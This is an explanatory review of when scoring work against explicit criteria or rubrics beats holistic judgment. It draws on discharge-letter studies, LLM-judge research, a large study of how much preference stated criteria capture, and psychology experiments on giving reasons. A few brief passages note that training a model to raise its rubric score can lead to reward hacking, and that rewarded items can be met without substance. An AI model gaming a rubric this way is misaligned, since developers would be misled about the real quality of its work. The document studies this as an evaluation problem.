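# When Breaking Quality into Explicit Criteria Improves Evaluation, and When Holistic Judgment Does Better

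## Criteria, rubrics, checklists and holistic judgment

People who judge essays, research plans or medical letters seldom have an answer key. They can make a *holistic judgment*, which is a single verdict on the whole piece of work. Or they can use *analytic scoring*, which means writing down *criteria*, scoring the work on each one separately and combining the scores. Criteria are stated features that a piece of work can meet fully, partly or not at all. A *rubric* is a set of criteria with a rule for scoring finished work against them. The idea comes from education, where many teachers reserve the word for instruments that also describe work at each score level. AI researchers use it more loosely.

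AI has made the choice between the two kinds of judgment more pressing. A program can check whether a model's code runs, but not whether its research plan is good. To evaluate work like research plans, developers now rely on rubrics, usually applied by an *LLM judge* (a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work). In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call such judges "indispensable" where no exact check exists. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace how rubrics spread from evaluating models to training them. A model trained with a flawed rubric can learn the rubric's flaws.

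### One letter, three judgments

When a patient leaves hospital, a hospital doctor writes a discharge letter to the patient's general practitioner (GP), covering what happened, what changed and what the GP should do next. Suppose two doctors each draft this letter for a patient going home after pneumonia, with one drug stopped and a blood test due in two weeks. The short draft reads well, but it omits the stopped drug and is vague about the blood test. The long draft includes everything, but the prose is cramped.

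A GP might grade each draft as a whole, giving the short one 2 out of 5 because it is unsafe to act on, and the long one 4. Or the GP might score each draft on separate criteria. In *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models*, five senior primary care physicians rated letters from 1 to 5 on completeness, conciseness, clarity, collegiality and follow-up plan, and answered one question about overall satisfaction. On those five criteria, the short draft might get 2, 5, 5, 5 and 3, and the long draft 5, 3, 3, 4 and 5, so both would total 20. Finally, the GP might choose between the drafts without scoring them, and would take the long one.

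The tie came from the adding. An *aggregation rule* is the formula or procedure that turns criterion scores into one verdict, and a plain sum is only the simplest. Count completeness and follow-up twice, and the long draft wins by 30 to 25 with no change to either letter. The software that Rao and Callison-Burch describe uses a weighted sum by default:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{W_+}$$

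Here $v_i$ is the result on criterion $i$ (1 if the work meets it, 0 if not, or a value in between), $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, and $W_+$ is the sum of the positive weights. Faults can carry negative weights, and the software sets any overall score below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

A *checklist* is a list of yes-or-no items used either to do work without omissions or to judge it. Answering the items still takes judgment. In *A novel curriculum to train physician assistant students*, two groups of raters checked the same discharge summaries for missing elements, and one group often marked elements as present that the other marked as missing.

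Graded scores are also vulnerable to the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria. A GP who likes the short draft's prose may give it 4 for completeness without noticing the missing drug. When the effect is strong, all five scores reflect the same overall impression.

Real letters produce the same disagreements between methods. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had 22 physicians review summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary by a physician and one by a model, and the reviewers didn't know which was which. The overall grades barely differed (3.67 for the model, 3.77 for the physicians), and reviewers had no clear preference. They rated the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, so the averages across these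 three criteria were almost identical (3.96 for the model, 3.95 for the physicians). But reviewers counted about 60% more errors in the model's summaries (2.91 per summary, against 1.82 for the physicians), a difference that neither the overall grade nor the average showed.

In a Dutch hospital, clinicians' holistic judgments favored physician-written discharge summaries over AI-generated ones, although the median rubric totals were equal. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' scores for 292 pairs of summaries on completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' and the model's summaries. But when the same clinicians were asked whether they would trust each summary for routine care, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries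 and 85.3% of the model's. The model's omissions may have mattered more than a summed score can reflect. The reviewers may also have recognized a machine's style and marked it down, a possibility that Mehri and colleagues raise. In addition, the scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which left little room for the totals to differ.

A third pattern comes from emergency physicians. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sentence patient summaries written by a model and by physicians. The model's summaries scored higher on accuracy, completeness and clinical utility, by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But when reviewers had to choose, they chose the model's summary 50 times and the physician's 38 times, with 11 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. This is partly because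 a choice doesn't record how much better one summary is, so more pairs are needed to show a difference. However, reviewers who chose the physician's summary often cited a detail of the patient's history that changed how they would approach the complaint. Such a detail can decide a choice while changing a completeness score by one point.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far repeated judgments, or different judges, give the same result. Raw agreement overstates it because judges sometimes agree by chance. *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter?* (Weetman, Spencer and colleagues, 2021) compared GPs' verdicts on 44 letters with those of the hospital clinicians who wrote them. They agreed on 24 letters, or 55%. The GPs approved 55% of the letters and the writers 82%, so if both had approved letters at random at those rates, they would have agreed 53% of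 the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.545 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) = 0.035, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Other coefficients handle chance differently and can give very different results. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026), five physicians scored 20 letters on 12 weighted items. For language and clarity, one standard coefficient (Gwet's AC2) was 0.88 and another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.02. Nearly every letter got a high mark, so the raters nearly always agreed but hardly distinguished one letter from another. Alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected if the marks were shuffled among the letters. When nearly all the marks are high, shuffling changes little,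 so alpha is low.

*Validity* is how far a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes the psychologist Truman Kelley, who asked in 1927 "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". Shepard (2016) explains that today's American testing standards tie validity to use, so the evidence has to support a particular reading of the scores for a particular purpose. A score can therefore be valid for one reader and nearly worthless for another. In *Quality and value of intensive care discharge summaries for general practitioners*, Daruwalla, Lamb and Mearns (2012) had three intensive-care doctors score 60 summaries. The doctors were highly consistent with one another (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their scores correlated at only 0.15 with those GPs gave the same summaries in a questionnaire. The GPs' threshold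 for acceptable was met by 76% of the summaries, and the hospital doctors' by 28%. The two groups used different scales, which may account for some of the gap.

### Three jobs for the same criterion

A junior doctor can use the criterion "gives any change of medication, with the reason" as a reminder while writing a letter. An auditor can use it to judge the finished letter, and a hospital can make it a target and reward departments for meeting it.

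In Weetman and colleagues' larger sample, GPs used their own judgment to sort 375 letters into successful and unsuccessful, and the researchers then coded the letters for 15 features from national guidance. The guidance had little effect as a reminder, since only one letter contained all 15 features. Some letter writers blamed the electronic template, whose boxes limited how much they could type.

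A few of the features were useful for judging the letters. A diagnosis appeared in 97.4% of the successful letters, but also in 74.5% of those GPs rejected, so including one was far from enough. Naming the patient's medicines did not reliably separate the two groups, and the patient's own concerns were about equally rare in both. GPs most often described the good letters as "clear", a word that appeared in 115 of 189 comments and is hard to turn into a yes-or-no item about content.

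British hospitals have to produce the letter within 24 hours. Weetman and colleagues report that hospitals had largely met the timeliness targets, while the content of the letters stayed uneven. This shows that hospitals could meet the deadline and still send poor letters, but it does not prove that the deadline made the content worse.

Success at one of these jobs is no evidence of success at the others. If a reminder works perfectly, every letter contains the item, and the item can no longer separate good letters from bad. An item that does separate them may stop doing so once a reward depends on it, because a hurried writer can type "medication reviewed" without reviewing anything and still get the mark. AI developers face this problem when they train a model to increase its rubric score. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers trained a model this way to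 write research plans, then asked experts which plans they preferred overall, because a higher rubric score could not show whether the plans had improved.

### Comparing methods without an answer key

To test whether analytic or holistic judgment works better, researchers need a standard for judging both. They have used four, each of which can give misleading results.

Agreement between judges is the easiest measure to obtain, but it can be high for the wrong reason. Judges who graded letters by length alone would agree almost perfectly. LLM judges make the problem worse because they tend to resemble one another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the distance between a judge's scores and human scores as an angle, with a smaller angle meaning a closer match. The best single judge was at 55 degrees on task quality, fairly near the human raters, but at 67 and 71 degrees on two more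 subjective rubrics, well outside the range of human disagreement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

Agreement with experts is more convincing, but experts disagree too. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts marked whether AI answers to professional questions met each criterion, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.589. The LLM judge GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the same experts. Once a judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, agreement can't show whether the judge is better still. The result also depends heavily on who counts as an expert, as the intensive-care letters suggest.

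The form of the experts' verdict matters even more. In most comparisons it is a holistic grade, which puts analytic scores at a disadvantage. A holistic grade reflects both the quality of the work and any biases that holistic graders share, such as a preference for fluent prose. Another holistic grader therefore gets credit for sharing those biases, while an analytic score without them is penalized for differing from the experts' grade, even where it is right.

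Using holistic grades as the standard can put analytic scores at a large disadvantage. Suppose the true quality of a set of letters has a variance of 1. Holistic graders share a preference for fluency unrelated to quality (variance 0.5), and each adds independent noise (variance 0.5). Analytic totals are unaffected by that preference but are noisier (variance 1). Both kinds of score then correlate 0.71 with true quality, so neither is better. Yet two holistic graders correlate 0.75 with each other, while the analytic total correlates only 0.50 with a holistic grade. A researcher who had only the grades would conclude that holistic judgment is clearly better. If the standard is instead a sum of human criterion scores, the comparison is biased toward analytic scoring.

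Comparing each method with human scores in its own format does not solve this. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports the highest agreement between models and human graders on a collection of essays with one overall grade each. On another collection, where humans had scored six separate traits, the best setup reached only 0.321 on a version of kappa, though analytic scoring did better on a third. The essays and scales differed along with the format, so the gap can't be attributed to the method. The best instructions also differed, since detailed guidelines helped with overall grades, while short keywords usually worked better for separate traits.

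Checking scores against later outcomes avoids the circularity of testing judgments against other judgments. Discharge letters are meant to keep patients safe, so the better scoring method should be the one whose scores better predict harm to patients. *Association of admission and patient characteristics with quality of discharge letters* cites earlier work that found more adverse events among patients whose letters were poor. But outcomes have many causes. In *Evaluating insulin information provided on discharge summaries in a secondary care hospital*, two patients with insulin discrepancies in their summaries were readmitted with diabetes-related problems, but the researchers could not attribute the readmissions to the summaries. Outcomes can also mislead. In *Patient reported experiences and readmissions for people with diabetes-related foot disease*, patients who received no written summary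 had a lower risk of readmission, possibly because staff had explained more to them in person.

The remaining standard is a known difference that the experimenter builds into the texts. For example, an experimenter can take a sound letter, delete the mention of a stopped drug, and see which method gives the damaged copy a lower score. Rao and Callison-Burch did something similar with 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Some combine qualities that rarely occur together, such as natural prose and false facts, to expose a judge that relies on overall impression. Their LLM judge matched the intended label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. It caught 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long, a weakness that might well have gone unnoticed without known labels. The labels themselves are open to some dispute, since a second round of annotation on half the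 conversations agreed with them at a kappa of 0.69.

This standard favors criteria because experimenters can only plant faults that someone has been able to name. They can easily delete a drug from a letter, but it is much harder to deliberately remove a doctor's sense of what a particular GP needs to know, because they would first have to say what that sense consists of.

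## How much of quality experts can put into words

A doctor's sense of what a particular GP needs to know is an example of *tacit knowledge*, which a person or community can use but cannot fully state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". If that holds for judgments of quality, analytic scoring misses something, because it can only use criteria that people can write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much it misses. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, stated criteria captured on average at least 85% of what their best model could predict about people's choices, but in creative writing and peer review they captured much less.

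### Why a list of criteria can fall short

According to Polanyi, people gain tacit knowledge only through experience and pass it on by sharing that experience. The sociologist Harry Collins later traced it to two origins, bodily skill and the social group. Newcomers absorb the social kind, which Collins calls *collective tacit knowledge*, by taking part in the group. No one can write it down because the group's norms change too often. Collins and Martin Kusch give the example of a love letter. If everyone followed the same published rules for writing one, a letter that followed them would no longer pass as genuine.

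Written rules don't remove the need for shared understanding. Spangher and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Daniel Ho on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) applied the argument to university teaching. Essay rubrics commonly list 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had collected more than 50 from published lists, and that collection was incomplete. Whichever dozen a teacher picks, some essays will be good or bad in ways the list leaves out. A marker may find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them.

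Sometimes a marker can name a criterion that is missing from the published list but can't use it, because publishing a fixed list implies a promise to students that nothing else will count. At other times the marker can't say what sets the work apart. A longer list would help in the first case, but it can't include a criterion that nobody can put into words.

Sadler uses *indeterminacy* for the general problem that preset criteria and a rule for combining them cannot always produce the right grade, however carefully the marker applies them. A list of criteria passes his strict test only if nobody can find an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but still not good.

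Sadler states most of the argument's limits. It doesn't apply where the criteria cover everything anyone means by quality, as when students design a method for solving a class of problems and the teacher measures only whether it works, how efficient it is, and how well it handles hard cases. His evidence comes from published research and conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often the anomalies occur. He assumes that each essay has a "true" grade but admits that the only way to check a grade is to make another judgment. A marker who thinks an essay is better than its criterion scores suggest may have noticed something real, or may just have liked the prose. Sadler accepts that indeterminacy "does not establish, by itself, a case for holistic appraisal", which has a record of order effects, halo effects and drifting standards.

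People also often don't know their criteria until they have seen some work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found this in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool in which GPT-4 suggested criteria for a model's outputs, and nine practitioners used it to edit the criteria and then mark sample outputs good or bad. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some went back to revise grades they had already given. Participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria still refined their criteria later.

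Criteria drift means that a list written in advance understates what people can articulate. It is not evidence of tacit knowledge, since the practitioners did write the new criteria down. A fair measurement has to let people develop their criteria as they work, over many rounds.

### Measuring what criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, with 317 million recorded preferences, mostly vote and engagement totals. They used choices people had already made rather than asking for new judgments, because people who are asked for a judgment tend to rely on what they can put into words. They built 42 prediction tasks from this data. In some, a gatekeeper had accepted or rejected a text, as when a software project merges a proposed change. In others, experts had picked a few winners from a pool, or a crowd had voted.

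For each task they compared three predictors:

- **Programs** run fixed checks on the text, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass.
- **Stated criteria** add features described in words, such as "single-purpose, reviewable change", which an LLM judge scores. A trained model then learns how to combine all the scores.
- **The full model** is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, trained directly on the texts and the recorded choices. In one version it also receives the criterion scores, and the better version counts.

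The *articulability gap* is the part of shared preference that the full model predicts and the stated criteria do not.

To measure prediction, they used the AUC (area under the curve). Take one text at random that people chose and one that they didn't. The AUC is the probability that the predictor scores the chosen text higher. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Since 0.5 is worth nothing, the share of predictable preference that stated criteria capture is

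$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full model}} - 0.5}$$

One task uses a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. Stated criteria predict which stories do well with an AUC of 0.665, and the full model reaches 0.792. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. Programs alone reach 0.609, which is 37%. These are shares of what the full model can predict, and its AUC is well short of 1. They leave out the rest of the variation, which includes personal taste and luck.

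A small share could just mean that the list of criteria was poor, so the researchers used four automated methods to search for better ones. In one, a language model describes what separates winners from losers in a set of examples, then does the same with examples that the current criteria get wrong. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written for rubrics, professional guides and online communities. For the stories, the AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, on a curve that levels off at about 0.668.

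To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals they haven't seen. If most of the animals in a new catch already carry tags, few remain untagged. Here the catch is the last round of proposed criteria, and $\mu$ is the fraction that nobody had proposed before. The criteria found so far make up $1-\mu$ of what the search tends to propose, and they raised the AUC by $G$. If the search tends to find valuable criteria first, the remaining $\mu$ is worth no more per unit than what came before, so

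$$\text{value not yet found} \le G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For the stories, $\mu$ was 0.367 and $G$ was 0.015, so the missing criteria should add at most 0.009 to the AUC. That would bring it to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The estimate is less reliable than its formula suggests. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting seven searches short and checking whether the later gains stayed under the bound. They write in a footnote that the bound held at all 30 cut-off points, but in their appendix it held at only 18. Eight of the ten clear failures came in the first two rounds, and from the third round on the bound held in 13 of 16 cases. On four tasks, including front-page popularity at the BBC, the criteria's score plus the bound reaches the full model's score, so more searching might close those gaps entirely.

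The bound also applies only to more searching of the same kind. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. A good fiction editor might state a criterion that neither published rubrics nor a language model would propose. To close the gap on the stories by itself, though, that criterion would have to help at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search did.

**Removing spurious signals.** Conversely, the full model may score well for reasons unrelated to quality. A model trained on upvotes can learn that stories with many short paragraphs do well, or pick up traces of when they were posted. To catch such signals, the researchers scrambled the words of each text. A feature that still predicts the outcome from scrambled text is measuring length, vocabulary or formatting, whatever it is called. They also checked whether each feature still predicted the outcome among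 texts of the same period, topic or length, and asked a language model whether the feature was related to quality. They then removed the spurious signals they could from the texts and corrected the scores for the rest.

Spangher and colleagues identified 70 spurious variables in the stories, and correcting for them lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737. Measured against the lower score, the stated criteria would capture about 70% of predictable preference instead of 57%. The full model still beats the criteria on stories, but it does so on only 3 of the 13 tasks corrected this way. On the other ten, it fell to the level of the criteria or below. Spangher and colleagues regard those ten results as uninformative because the correction also removes real quality, since a longer story may be a better one. That is a fair defense of the method, but it leaves the size of the gap between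 the model and the criteria uncertain on most tasks.

### Results by field

Only 28 of the 42 tasks have a full-model result from which a share can be calculated. The averages and ranges below are calculated from the AUCs that Spangher and colleagues report, before the correction for spurious signals.

| Field | Average articulated share | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 89% | 72% (merged code changes) | 99% (match with official contest solutions) |
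| Mathematics | 88% | 74% (votes on answers) | 95% (match with reference solutions) |
| Law and policy | 86% | 85% (public comments that changed a rule) | 88% (public comments that got a response) |
| Journalism | 85% | 68% (engagement on Twitter) | 95% (homepage placement) |
| Humor | 83% | 68% (moderators' removals, five forums) | 96% (moderators' removals, one joke forum) |
| Creative writing | 67% | 27% (moderators' removals, four forums) | 100% (a top-50 list of stories) |
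| Peer review | 61% | 58% (citations) | 64% (papers picked for special presentation) |

The field averages obscure which tasks were measured and how much results differ between them. The law average covers only two tasks, both about public comments on proposed US regulations, so it is not evidence about judging a legal brief. Even in code, criteria capture much less of a maintainer's decision to merge a change than of the choice among answers to a stated question.

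The lowest figure in the table, 27%, is low partly because it pools four Reddit forums with different norms under one set of weights. When the researchers fitted the weights separately for each forum, the criteria's AUC rose from 0.606 to between 0.696 and 0.837. The criteria could largely express the standards moderators applied within each forum, but moderators in different forums cared about different criteria. Without this task, the creative-writing average would be 77%. Separate weights did not help on eight other tasks where the researchers tried them, including story upvotes and all three peer-review tasks.

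Stated criteria captured 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes on a large joke forum, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs did badly across the humor tasks, with a median of about 30%, so most of what people like in a joke can be described but not mechanically checked. The two strongest criteria were misdirection followed by a reveal, which is a standard comic technique, and how likely the joke was to spread.

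That second criterion, "likely to spread", counts as articulable even though it comes close to restating the outcome. Judges can apply it only if they already know what sort of joke people pass on, and the criterion leaves much of that knowledge unstated. A language model may have picked it up from its training data, but a person who didn't know the forum might get nothing from the same words. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that articulability depends on the judge. Length may also partly explain the difference between jokes and stories, since jokes are short and longer texts tended to have larger gaps among the crowd-vote tasks.

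### Results by kind of verdict

On average, stated criteria captured 89% of predictable preference when experts picked a few winners, 77% when a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each text, and 73% when a crowd voted. The order was the same within peer review, but the differences were small: 64% for papers picked for special presentation, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

Spangher and colleagues see this as support for Collins. If collective tacit knowledge comes from many people's shared norms, verdicts that involve more people should be harder to articulate. Across the 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people deciding (rank correlation 0.46). But they note in an appendix that this correlation mostly repeats the same finding, since crowd votes involve many people by definition. Other differences between crowds and juries could also explain it.

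One such difference is that crowds respond to things other than quality. On the story forum, the timing of a post and its position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. Among stories at similar positions, the gap between the full model and the criteria shrank by about 30%. Upvotes and citations reflect attention as well as merit, so a rubric that fails to predict attention may still measure merit just as well. The features that predicted citations agreed only moderately with those that predicted expert picks of the same papers (a rank correlation of 0.47).

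Expert juries may also favor work whose strengths are easy to name, because they may have to justify their selections. The high share for expert picks would then reflect how juries decide rather than how much of the work's quality anyone can state.

### What the gap contains

Spangher and colleagues define the gap as what their criteria failed to predict, and then test explanations other than tacit knowledge one at a time. They do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge.

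A weak judge is one possible reason the criteria's AUC isn't higher. An ideal judge would raise it by an estimated 0.031 at most. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge would add an estimated 0.05 at most, and that much only in peer review. The main results used Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model, as the judge, so the estimate for an ideal judge is an extrapolation.

Another candidate is how the criteria combine. Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *Creative Quality Alignment* that separate scores for creative work miss the interactions between its dimensions, since a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, which constrains the tone. Their experiment offers little support for this. It compared a model before and after training on about 100 examples of expert reasoning, using 20 literary items (p = 0.041), and did not compare a rubric with holistic judgment. The larger study tested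 the idea more directly by giving the criterion scores to several kinds of model that can represent interactions. None predicted people's choices better, so on those tasks the loss happened before anyone combined the scores.

Two people then read 50 texts per task that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria. The readers could name what most of these texts had in common, which was clear writing, a twist at the end, or a new concept or style. "Clear" was also the GPs' favorite word for a good discharge letter. People evidently have words for these qualities, and almost any rubric can include "clear" or "original". But a judge still has to recognize clarity in a particular text, and can't recognize originality without knowing what else people have written.

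One experiment supports this for citations. The researchers gave the criteria model a crude memory of the field by adding data on how well the most similar papers had done. This closed 46% of the gap, and the memory alone (0.739) predicted citations better than all the stated criteria in that test (0.627). The finding fits Collins's idea that people learn a group's standards by immersion, but it did not extend to jokes, where the same kind of memory did not help.

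Another experiment suggests that much of what the criteria miss in stories is easy to put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing its upvotes, and the researchers trained a new model on the descriptions instead of the stories. It reached an AUC of 0.771, against 0.802 for a model trained on the full text and 0.665 for the criteria, so the descriptions recovered about three quarters of the gap between the criteria and the full text. They worked just as well with all evaluative language removed. They mainly conveyed what happens in the story and in what tone, and a fixed list of criteria can't include most of that because it is different in every story. But the descriptions don't explain why readers preferred one story to another, which the new model still had to learn from tens of thousands of votes.

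The researchers also tested holistic judgment by asking the LLM judge the outcome question directly, without any criteria. On citations, it scored 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the stated criteria and 0.888 for the full model. Holistic judgment was about level with the criteria on jokes (0.724 against 0.721) and worse on stories (0.607 against 0.669). The citation score may be high partly because the judge's training data included famous papers.

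### What the gap costs

A gap in AUC matters most when someone has to choose. For tasks where people had picked from a group, such as several answers to one question, Spangher and colleagues calculated *selection regret*, which is how much more often the full model's top-ranked option matched the human choice than the criteria's did. Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, including citations (17 percentage points), paper acceptance (11) and story upvotes (6). When the two top-ranked options differed, the human choice matched the full model's 4.4 times as often as the criteria's for citations, but only 1.5 times as often for stories.

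A small gap doesn't always mean a small regret. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but the regret was larger (about 7 points for accepted answers and 1 for votes). When the candidates are close in quality, a slightly worse predictor picks the wrong one more often.

They then looked at machine-written text, where a developer might use criteria for selection or training. For each prompt, three families of language model wrote 18 responses under varied instructions, and the criteria and the full model were each used to rank the pool. The full model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top choice was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top choice was a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue,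 with top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's was a quiet first-person account with the opposite scores. Each top choice came around tenth of 22 in the other ranking.

From this they conclude that selecting responses by stated criteria loses preferences that the criteria leave out. The evidence for machine-written text is thin. No person judged these responses, so nobody knows which favorites readers would have liked. Some asymmetry is also built into the comparison, because the full model can learn much of what the criteria measure from the text, but the criteria don't measure what only the full model has learned. Ranking a fixed pool of responses is also a milder test than training a model to raise its score, which can lead to reward hacking. The researchers left that training to future work.

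They recommend measuring the gap first, relying on rubrics where it is small, and possibly leaving the judgment to people where it is large and training on examples doesn't close it. The regret figures complicate the first step, because a rubric that predicts preferences well across a whole field can still be poor at identifying the best of several good answers.

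## How giving reasons changes a judgment

A judge who uses a rubric has to examine the work feature by feature, which can change their opinion of the whole. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that this kind of analysis can make the judgment worse. The effect seems to depend on the task, and several psychologists have tried to work out which tasks suit analysis.

### Jam, courses and posters

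Wilson and Schooler had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one, then compared their ratings with experts'. Half of the students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking the jams before rating them, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The ratings of students who didn't list reasons correlated 0.55 with the experts', a figure that Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* takes from a book by the science writer Jonah Lehrer. The students who listed reasons agreed with the experts less.

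In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, again with expert opinion as the standard. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler give a separate explanation for each kind of analysis. People who look for reasons may settle on poor criteria and base their choice on them. For example, a student who can't describe a jam's flavor might write about its lumps and then mark it down for being lumpy. Rating many attributes makes opinions more moderate, perhaps because every course turns out to have some good points and some bad ones. The judge then distinguishes less between the best and the worst.

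The attribute ratings are the closer parallel to analytic scoring, but the students didn't use a rubric. They made the final choice themselves, and nobody added up their ratings to see whether choosing by the total would have worked better. The experiments show that analysis can worsen the holistic judgment that follows it, but not how good the separate scores were. Expert opinion is also a debatable standard, since a student can reasonably like a jam that experts don't.

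Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested the effect without relying on experts. Two groups of students evaluated posters, and each student took one home. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) reports that about three weeks later, the students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues accept that changing one's mind after reflection isn't necessarily a mistake. But they argue that people often form satisfactory preferences without analyzing their reasons, and that the reasons they come up with when they do may just be the ones that come to mind most easily at that moment.

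This would explain why tacit knowledge makes the problem worse. Sieck and colleagues (1999) suggest that when the relevant information is hard to put into words, people who must justify a judgment rely more on irrelevant features. They also cite a study in which analyzing the reasons for an action made people's predictions about it less accurate and more confident. In other experiments that Hogarth describes, putting thoughts into words made people worse at recognizing things they had seen and at solving problems that require insight, but not at solving more analytical problems.

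Hogarth also warns against generalizing from the jam and poster studies. People who know where a preference came from are less likely to change it when they think about reasons. In one study, people whose decision aid made them state their reasons were more satisfied with their choices than people who had no aid. Forecasters who split an estimate into parts, judge each part and combine the results tend to be more accurate than those who guess the total.

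### Tasks where reasons help

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. In one task, people judged how much others would like certain advertisements. In the other, they estimated facts such as the length of the Amazon. One group only answered, and the other also had to give reasons. Giving reasons made the judgments of advertisements worse and the factual estimates better.

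Hogarth's explanation is that almost nobody knows which features make an advertisement popular or how to combine them, but how much a person likes an advertisement is a fair guide to how much other people will. When people estimate the length of the Amazon, the first number that comes to mind may be left over from some other distance, and a little reasoning can correct it. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

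Hogarth counts the advertisement result as a replication of Wilson and Schooler, although it used different material. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* tested learned judgments instead of preferences. Participants had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. One task depended on remembering similar past cases, where justification should have hurt, and the other on weighing and combining information, where it should have helped. Justification changed neither accuracy nor the strategies people used, and only lowered their confidence. Justifying an occasional judgment may be a weaker intervention than listing reasons before every one.

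The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue, in a book that Dewey reviews in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgment fails to replicate. Their criticism covers a large literature and doesn't settle whether the jam result holds, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a study of 49 students.

### Hammond's cognitive continuum

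The psychologist Kenneth Hammond had already proposed a general account of how tasks and ways of thinking interact. His *cognitive continuum theory* places both on a scale from intuition to analysis. Intuition is fast, mostly outside awareness, and roughly averages the available cues (pieces of information such as the width of a road). Analysis is slow and conscious, and follows explicit rules. Most thinking falls between the two, and Hammond called this *quasi-rationality*, or common sense.

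Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, list the task features that should draw people towards one end or the other. The main ones are these:

| Feature of the task | Intuition | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | More than five | Few |
| Presentation | All at once | One after another |
| Measurement | By perception, unreliable | By instrument, reliable |
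| Overlap among cues | High | Low |
| Division into parts beforehand | Little | Much |
| Rule for combining cues | None known | Known |
| Certainty of the outcome, given the cues | Low | High |

The theory claims that the features on this list induce the corresponding way of thinking, and that people judge more accurately when their thinking matches the task. The first claim could be true and the second false, because a task's features may lead people to use intuition where a formula would be more accurate.

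It also predicts that intuitive judgments will rarely be exactly right but seldom far off, while analytic answers will usually be very accurate, with an occasional huge mistake.

### Engineers and roads

Hammond and colleagues had 21 highway engineers judge 40 stretches of two-lane road in rural Colorado for beauty, safety and traffic capacity. Each engineer spent about 20 hours on the study. Engineers have no formula for beauty, broadly agree on what makes a road safe, and can calculate capacity from an official manual. The researchers therefore expected beauty to suit intuition, capacity to suit analysis, and safety to fall between them.

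For each quality, the engineers first rated the roads from film strips. At least a week later they rated them from bar graphs showing eight to ten features, and in a third session they wrote a formula for rating any such road. The researchers measured accuracy by correlating the answers with a separate standard for each quality: the judgments of 91 citizens for beauty, seven years of accident rates for safety, and the manual's calculation for capacity.

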